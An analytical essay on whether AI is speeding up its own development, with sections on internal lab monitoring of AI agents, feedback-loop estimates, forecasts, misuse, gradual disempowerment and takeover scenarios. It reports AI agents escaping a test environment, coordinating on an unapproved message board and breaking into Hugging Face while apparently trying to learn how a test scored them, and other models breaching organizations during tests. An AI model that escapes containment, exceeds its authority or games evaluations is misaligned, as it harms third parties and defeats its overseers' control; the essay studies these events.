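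## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The best evidence for Musk's claim would be AI progress that keeps getting faster because AI is doing the research. High test scores don't establish this, because a model could pass every existing test and still have taken as long to build as the one before it.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. A system makes a recursive gain if it helps produce a successor that needs less work to make the next comparable improvement. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to speed up progress even if the supply of human researchers and computer chips stays the same. This corresponds to a positive *k* in the growth model described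 earlier.

In practice, the supply of staff and computing power is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Progress could therefore speed up without any help from AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out that AI can do more of the work without speeding up progress. If AI took over half of a laboratory's tasks but did them only as fast as the people it replaced, the next model would arrive no sooner.

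### Faster coding and faster research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) is the fullest account from inside a company. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

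Faster coding also speeds up research only to the extent that coding was holding it up. If writing code takes half the time on a project, coding eight times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster. At Anthropic, for example, human code review has become a bottleneck, and staff now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using its Claude Mythos Preview model with what they would have produced without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

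There are good reasons to discount it further. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, AI tools slowed experienced software developers down. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that people also use AI for low-value tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. In a possible example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Claude didn't save the company four years of work, because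 nobody had been about to spend that long on them.

Anthropic's tests of research ability provide more direct evidence. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the speedup depends on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't carry over to real training. Still, the difference between the two models suggests that AI is very good at improving something when people have set the goal and a computer can score every attempt, as in Go and formal mathematics.

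In another study, Anthropic gave the agents more freedom, letting them propose their own hypotheses and design every experiment to find out whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the percentage of a performance gap they closed. The gap was the difference between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

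Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Anthropic's best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The sample favored the models because it consisted of human mistakes, so the rise is more informative than either figure alone. On 127 other moments when the researcher's choice had been good, the models did better only about 20% of the time. These results suggest Claude would be useful for a second opinion but a poor replacement for the researcher.

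Marcus says in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control, and that AGI will require new ideas. He understates the experiments, but he is right that people still chose what to work on. Anthropic answers that major ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

Anthropic also argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, but this goes too far. If choosing problems is 5% of the work and AI did the other 95% instantly, research would go 20 times faster. That would be a single jump in speed. It would compound only if each new model also made the remaining 5% faster or better.

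### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. At level 0, AI isn't involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involvement.

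By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but had not reached level 5 in any area. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

The index doesn't measure speed, though. The jump from 1% to 26% may also make the underlying change look more abrupt than it was. If a large group of tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up to it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&amp;D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two other weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

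Anthropic's figures on oversight may matter more to someone who fears losing control of AI. People supervise the company's AI agents, but other software does most of the monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human.

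OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI had reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run models that write code had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. The growth suggests that OpenAI finds these models well worth paying for. But if progress didn't speed up to match, each improvement took more effort.

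Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's policy research center CSET, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It warns that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

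### Whether progress is getting faster

More is publicly known about how capable AI models are than about how companies build them, because anyone with access to a finished model can test it. If AI were speeding up its own development enough to matter, new models should be improving at an increasing rate.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to find the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the person's working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

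According to Anthropic, the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Its examples are Claude Opus 3, which managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6, which managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. The change from seven months to four is a real acceleration, but an explosion would need the doubling time to keep shrinking. In Anthropic's examples, the doubling time lengthened from about 2.7 months in the first year, when the horizon grew about 22-fold, to four months in the second, when it grew eightfold, though three models are too few to establish a slowdown.

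METR's estimates are least reliable for the longest time horizons. It has few tasks that take people more than 16 hours, so when a model succeeds at nearly all of the tasks, METR has little data on the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to half. METR estimated that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours and said this was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. The test could therefore miss a sudden acceleration that began now.

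The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, so it can keep rising after models have mastered some of them. Epoch estimates that the best score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, at around 15 points a year. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. So growth clearly sped up once, then held steady during the two years in which AI took over most of Anthropic's coding.

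In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring of 2026, Todd argued that an acceleration might be starting but that it was too early to tell. Mythos had appeared only two months after Anthropic's previous leading model, but it was a single data point. Its jump might also have come from an unusually large increase in training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) that Anthropic couldn't repeat. Todd's caution looks sensible given the later ECI figures.

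AI could be contributing to its own development even when growth is steady. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, as Thorstad argues, progress would slow down unless research effort kept rising, and AI may be supplying part of that increase. This feedback could still be too weak to make progress accelerate.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate this strength by following an improvement in algorithms around the loop and multiplying three quantities:

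1. How many points a model gains on the ECI when algorithms become more efficient.
2. How much each extra point adds to research effort.
3. How much efficiency improves when research effort grows, which they call the return to research.

Efficiency here means how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

For the first quantity, they estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the third, they assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return 1. The second quantity has almost no direct evidence, so they calculate how large it would have to be and get about 15% more research effort per point.

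They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's leading model in early 2025, when studies hadn't clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold of 15%. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

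At 9%, an initial 10% improvement in algorithms leads to further improvements of about 6%, then 3%, and the total approaches 23%. Chalmers used this kind of shrinking series to show how the argument for an explosion could fail. At 15%, each improvement would lead to another of the same size.

The comparison is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and making researchers more productive adds less to research effort than the figure suggests, because research also needs computing. Both considerations make the feedback look weaker. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and they believe the gain per point has been rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the gain over the last four would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. They therefore don't rule out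 a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates differ a lot. Keeping the other assumptions fixed, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
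| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate were right, a fourfold productivity gain would put Anthropic over the threshold, but a twofold gain, or about 4% per point, would not.

But the estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year is hard to reconcile with the ECI. In this model, that improvement would add about 15 points a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add another 9 or 10 points, for a total of around 25. Epoch observed a rise of only 14 or 15 points a year. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the total would be 16 to 18, which is much closer. This is a reason to prefer the lower estimate, and with it the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although data on the training compute of recent models is poor.

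In their 2025 report *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine what would happen after AI had taken over AI research. They focus on software, which can improve without new chip factories. The key quantity in their analysis is close to the return to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If that number is more than one, and better software adds to research effort in proportion, *k* is positive and progress speeds up.

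The return of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use is exactly on this boundary, so a small error in either direction would change the forecast. According to the studies they cite, including Eth and Davidson's, past software progress doesn't appear to have been strong enough to accelerate with a fixed number of researchers. An explosion would therefore depend on AI supplying the extra research effort.

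### What could hold it down

Even a large supply of AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. If AI produced ten times as many ideas and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. Better researchers could partly compensate by choosing better experiments, but nobody knows by how much. One study tried to measure how well research labor can substitute for experimental computing, but its findings were inconclusive.

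Some algorithms may also help only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling efficiency alone leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400. Real progress is unlikely to be this rigid, but a study they cite found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year in the largest models and only 1.5-fold in small ones. If AI research depends on scale in this way, a burst of better ideas wouldn't help much until companies had built more data centers.

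AI might also speed up only some parts of the work, leaving the rest as a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the slower parts too. During a spurt, progress could easily look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in a narrow range of abilities, such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check answers quickly. AI might then get much better at making itself efficient without getting much better at medicine or management. This is only partly reassuring, because hacking depends heavily on software skills.

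In another feedback loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. The added chips could relieve a shortage of computing power, but data centers take much longer to build than software takes to copy, and they need electricity and residents' consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

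### Forecasts and calls to slow down

In August 2025 METR published forecasts of whether AI progress, measured by a combination of computing and algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of prediction) put it at 8%. In May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

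These forecasts differ less than they seem to, because they concern different things. An AI could build its own successor but take as long as people would have. It could also be able to build one while a company kept people in charge of the work. Clark may simply be more optimistic about AI, but someone could consistently accept both his figure and the superforecasters'.

In June, Anthropic described three possible futures. AI progress might stall, AI might do most of the research while people still set the direction, or AI might take over the work completely and build its own successors. Anthropic thought the second was the most likely on present evidence. It said of the third, "We are not there yet", and added that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable.

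Dario Amodei was less guarded in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He seems to have used the term differently from his company. In June, Anthropic had applied it to an AI that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and five days after the essay it reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area of its research. If the term means only that AI helps build better AI, Amodei's statement is clearly true but much less dramatic. He called for government regulation and a broader slowdown, and Anthropic has said it will let several outside organizations place evaluators inside the company.

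A joint statement reproduced by Clark, whose supporters include the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, says more cautiously that leading AI companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research" and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. It still warns of a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than people can understand or control. The first claim is about what companies believe, and they have a commercial reason to sound close to success. But even if they are wrong, preparing is worthwhile if the risk is large enough to justify the effort.

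Anthropic says it would slow or temporarily pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks verification would be difficult, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if progress accelerated, even a small lead in skill could grow into a large lead in power, which would make cheating more tempting when a pause was most needed.

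*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* recommends that companies track the pace of software progress, test whether AI can do difficult research by itself, and measure productivity with controlled experiments as well as surveys. It also calls for outside oversight and strong information security to be in place by the time the warning signs appear. Waiting for proof of a self-sustaining acceleration would be riskier, because the proof would have to come from several successive models, and each might be more capable than the safeguards were designed to handle.

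## Dangers from AI that do not depend on a singularity

AI could do great harm even if it never speeds up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February with the support of more than 30 countries and international organizations, deals mostly with such harm. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists the safety report's three categories of risk as malicious use, malfunctions (including a possible loss of control), and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy.

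Those categories sort the dangers by cause. The dangers can also be ranked by how much has to be true before the harm happens, from those that require little, such as faulty hospital software, to the singularity, which requires the most.

| Claim | What it assumes | Best evidence | Could people reverse the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is doing harm now | Organizations rely on systems that make mistakes | Known failures, such as a tool that missed most sepsis cases | Usually, but too late for some victims |
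| AI will eliminate many jobs | AI does the work cheaply and well, and employers adopt it widely | Losses in a few occupations, with little effect on total employment | Partly, through new work and income support |
| People will use AI to cause a disaster | A capable model, someone who wants to do harm, and weak defenses | High scores in hacking contests and on laboratory protocols | Damaged systems yes, deaths no |
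| AI agents will cause serious accidents | Developers let agents act, and safeguards fail | The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 | So far, yes |
| People will gradually lose influence | AI replaces most human work, and institutions stop needing people | Historical comparisons, such as states that live on oil | Perhaps not |
| AGI will cause a catastrophe without an explosion | AGI, heavy dependence on it, and a flaw that people don't correct in time | Misbehavior in tests, and expert opinion | Perhaps not |
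| A singularity will end human control | Self-sustaining acceleration, harmful goals, and nobody able to stop the result | AI's growing share of AI research, though no clear sign that the loop sustains itself | No, by definition |

The order is partly a matter of judgment. Misuse could go above lost jobs, for example, because criminals can use AI without waiting for employers to adopt it.

### Present harms and lost jobs

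"General-purpose AI systems are already causing real-world harm," according to the safety report, as quoted by ASIS International. Models make up information, write flawed code and give misleading medical advice. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* adds that no combination of current methods prevents every failure.

Much simpler software can hurt people too. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it could rely on a diagnosis the doctor had already made. In hospitals it missed two thirds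 of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Explaining this failure doesn't require a theory of machine goals, and a hospital can fix it by no longer using the tool.

For AI to eliminate many jobs, employers have to adopt it on a large scale, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products that use those methods and from people's use of the products, and they think each stage has its own speed limit. One of their precedents is electricity, which hardly improved productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how people worked. They note that in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

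That share is probably higher by now, and Gates reasonably argues that software that people can talk to will spread faster than electric motors did. So far, though, employment figures support Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepted their forecast for jobs. Their reply to him, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), gives his reasons: unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

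Some people have lost work to AI, particularly copywriters and translators. But mass unemployment would happen only if machines took over jobs faster than people found new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep moving to tasks that machines can't yet do, while Gates expects AI to break that pattern.

### Misuse, and whether to restrict or defend

Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, even though a hospital may need years to change its procedures. Gates, too, considers misuse more urgent than loss of control.

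There is good evidence that AI has some of the relevant abilities. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, highlights the report's findings that AI agents have reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions and that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, scores the feasibility of the laboratory protocols the models write. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, the score for work with bacteria had risen to almost nine out of ten by 2026, above the threshold of five.

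There is much less evidence about the resulting harm. Someone with a feasible protocol would still have to produce the weapon, and the safety report found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real risk. Computer Weekly quotes the report as saying that malicious use "remains difficult to assess", because systematic data on how common and how severe it is are lacking.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen society's defenses than try to keep dangerous models from spreading. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. They therefore want better screening of orders for synthetic biology, bounties for people who report software flaws, and help for hospitals, schools and power grids that can't defend themselves. They also say that free tools have been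 finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that defenders have gained more from them than attackers have.

The break-in at Hugging Face gives them some support. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models against the intruders, because the US government had made the developers limit the models' cybersecurity abilities. It had to use Chinese models instead, which shows how a restriction aimed at attackers can also hinder their victims.

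Their argument is weaker for disease. A company can repair software within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. They concede that when the first internet worms spread, attackers had the advantage for a while, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. A similar interval with an engineered virus could kill a very large number of people before defenses were ready. Restrictions that delayed such a model by only a few months would still be worthwhile if governments used the time to prepare.

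### Agents that exceed their authority

In July 2026, during a test of several models' hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. METR, which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack of July 11 to 13. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also got into other companies' systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. The incident ended, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026),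 with OpenAI asking Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learning that they no longer worked.

The agents exceeded their authority, since nobody had asked them to leave the test or attack another company. They don't seem to have been trying to cause damage. Early reports said they were looking for the answers to a benchmark, while METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. Russell's coffee robot had no malice either, but it was dangerous because it treated people as obstacles to its task.

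The break-in isn't evidence of a singularity, because nothing the agents did made the next model more capable or quicker to build, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

A commentary from the University of Sydney blames "a gross failure of security governance" and objects that talk of an agent "going rogue" shifts responsibility from the company to the technology. OpenAI was certainly at fault, but the security failure explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them did so without being told to. OpenAI itself concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026).

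The same article reports that the behavior behind the attack had appeared in May, more than two months earlier. OpenAI missed several warning signs, and Hugging Face went public before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. The late detection is more worrying than the escape itself, because people can switch off a misbehaving system only if they notice the misbehavior.

Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. Incidents at more than one company make it hard to dismiss the problem as one laboratory's carelessness.

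### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if AI improved steadily, no system escaped or plotted against anyone, and every machine did what its owner asked. Disempowerment here means that people can no longer command resources or influence what happens in any meaningful way.

Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. Labor has received around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of it. Governments need their citizens' taxes, as well as soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order.

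If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and people would matter less as customers. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and a state with automated police would have less to fear from protest. Kulveit and colleagues compare such states to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their people.

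People might not notice that they were losing control of the economy to machines, because they could be getting richer. If the economy grew twentyfold while people's share of it fell to a tenth, they would have twice as much as before, but machines would direct most economic activity. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many couldn't afford necessities.

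Stopping this would be hard, since a company or country that kept people in charge would lose ground to those that didn't. If a government taxed AI, as Gates proposes, and paid everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Owning shares might not protect them for long either. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, but it still lost power to entrepreneurs. The process might be permanent, because reversing it would take the economic and political power that people had already lost.

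The argument is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is limited. Norway has stayed democratic despite its great oil wealth, though its institutions predate the oil and its people still work and pay taxes. Pensioners mostly don't work, but governments still court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that voting has never had to protect a population in which hardly anyone's work was needed. That is true, but it also means nobody knows how well voting would protect such a population.

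The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people in nearly everything. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), all the gradual accounts it discusses assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while companies and armies still needed many people, most of the pressure toward disempowerment would disappear.

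Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes wouldn't solve the problem, because those wishes contribute to it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking warning signs, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. They also propose mandatory human oversight and higher taxes on AI revenue. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, however, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

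### AGI without an explosion

If AGI arrived after years of steady progress, several companies would probably have it at about the same time, and perhaps none would gain the decisive lead that Bostrom described. A catastrophe could still follow if people came to rely on millions of copies of an AI model to run power grids, supply chains and weapons. Unlike human managers, who mostly make different mistakes, copies of one model can all have the same flaw, which might appear only in a situation that nobody had tested.

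The July break-in is a small example of many agents going wrong together. But these agents were in the same test and could exchange messages, so copies doing separate jobs might not behave the same way.

People could also hand over control one industry at a time. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that this would happen after AGI and lead to human extinction, which is a very high personal estimate. In his scenario, automated industries become able to sustain an economy without people, who then die out through pollution, war or a shortage of resources.

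Narayanan and Kapoor think this picture of AI is mistaken. They call AI "normal technology", meaning that it is transformative, like electricity or the internet, but still a tool. They reject treating it as a separate species, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. They predict that people and organizations will stay in control and that controlling AI will become a growing part of most jobs.

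Their best argument is that greater ability does not quickly bring greater power when learning depends on trials in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned games such as chess within hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes could kill people. New drugs and economic policies also require slow trials on people. A machine that thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait for the results. This supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks and makes a sudden transformation of the whole economy hard to believe.

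Narayanan and Kapoor's view is less convincing as a reason not to worry. They think AI's risks come mainly from its deployment rather than its development, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI. They also describe their forecast as the median outcome and don't give probabilities, so it could be right about the median and still leave a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies directly to them and disputes their claim that people can rely on controlling AI without aligning it. The 2026 incidents support the reply on this point, since OpenAI's controls failed when its models behaved badly.

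### Multiplying the conditions

The singularity comes last in the table because so much has to go wrong. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI development becomes self-sustaining at 50%. If it does, there is a 40% chance that the resulting systems have goals that conflict with people's. If both of these happen, there is a 30% chance that nobody can stop them. The chance of all three is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%

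The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a claim can be fairly unlikely even when no single part of it is unlikely. A disaster in which a terrorist uses an obedient AI model does not require any of these three conditions.

Misuse also has conditions. Someone must want to do it, get the materials and avoid being caught, and the model must actually help. The multiplication therefore doesn't show that misuse is more likely than 6%.

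The calculation also counts only one route to a loss of control. If development never becomes self-sustaining, people might still lose control gradually or to an ordinary AGI. Giving that a 10% chance adds 5 percentage points (0.5 × 0.1), for a total of 11%. Small errors in the three original figures also matter. Raising each by ten points doubles the original result to 12%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to 2.4%. A skeptic can also make almost any claim look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, since ten steps at 80% each give only about 11%.

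Finally, the sum leaves out how bad each outcome would be. If losing control led to extinction, a 6% chance of it would mean about 480 million expected deaths, compared with 500,000 for a 50% chance of an attack that killed a million people. A low probability is therefore a poor reason to ignore the worst case, though it may make sense to deal with a more likely danger first.

### What experts have said

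The May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Gates signed, ranks the danger "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The statement gives no probability or cause.

In December 2024, in the largest recent survey, the research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the results, which appeared in September 2026. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was about 18%. About a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%.

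The question combined extinction with disempowerment, so someone who expected only the slow decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe could have given a high figure. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, which asked about extinction from AI alone, produced an estimate of about 3% this century.

Wording affected the AI Impacts answers on timing too. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. The two questions differ, but hardly enough to explain a 56-year gap. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The 10% risk estimate mainly reflects how seriously these researchers take the danger.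 Hinton, who also gives 10%, for human extinction within a decade, says that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

The closest recent figures on an intelligence explosion come from a much smaller survey that Cybernews ran in October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% of the 103 researchers thought recursive self-improvement already existed, and another 21% expected it within two years. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% found it somewhat plausible. With so few respondents, these percentages could be off by about nine points even if the sample were perfectly random.

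These answers aren't estimates of an explosion, because the survey's definition of recursive self-improvement didn't require each step to come faster than the last.

Experts also see large risks in the near term. In a study by two MIT groups, published in June 2026, a panel of 272 experts gave a 21% chance that cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons would cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the study counted any loss above $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output, as a catastrophe, so this figure isn't comparable to a 10% chance of extinction.

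### Whether the singularity is a distraction

Many people who work on present harms object to talk of a singularity because it draws attention away from those harms. Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this argument. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they consider familiar problems, such as weaker democratic institutions and stronger authoritarian governments, more likely than speculative extinction scenarios. They also argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting probabilities on AI risk.

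The charge has some merit in the case of Hugging Face. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Altman and Musk both announced that the singularity had begun. When executives present a security failure as a turning point in history, they make it sound as if nobody was responsible. It would have been more useful to ask why OpenAI had run the test with reduced safeguards and who had missed the warnings.

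The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that people can give some risks low priority by labeling them "speculative". Bostrom's point about having no second attempt supports this view. According to the safety report, governments therefore face a dilemma, because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed (reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2026).

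Worrying about one kind of danger doesn't seem to stop people from worrying about the other. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40% of researchers wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, yet most respondents thought the major risks came from how people would use AI and how its spread would affect society. Some measures help with both kinds of danger. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people on each side of the debate support transparency, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers. For example, an auditor who had caught the warning signs at OpenAI would have prevented an ordinary crime and learned something about loss of control.

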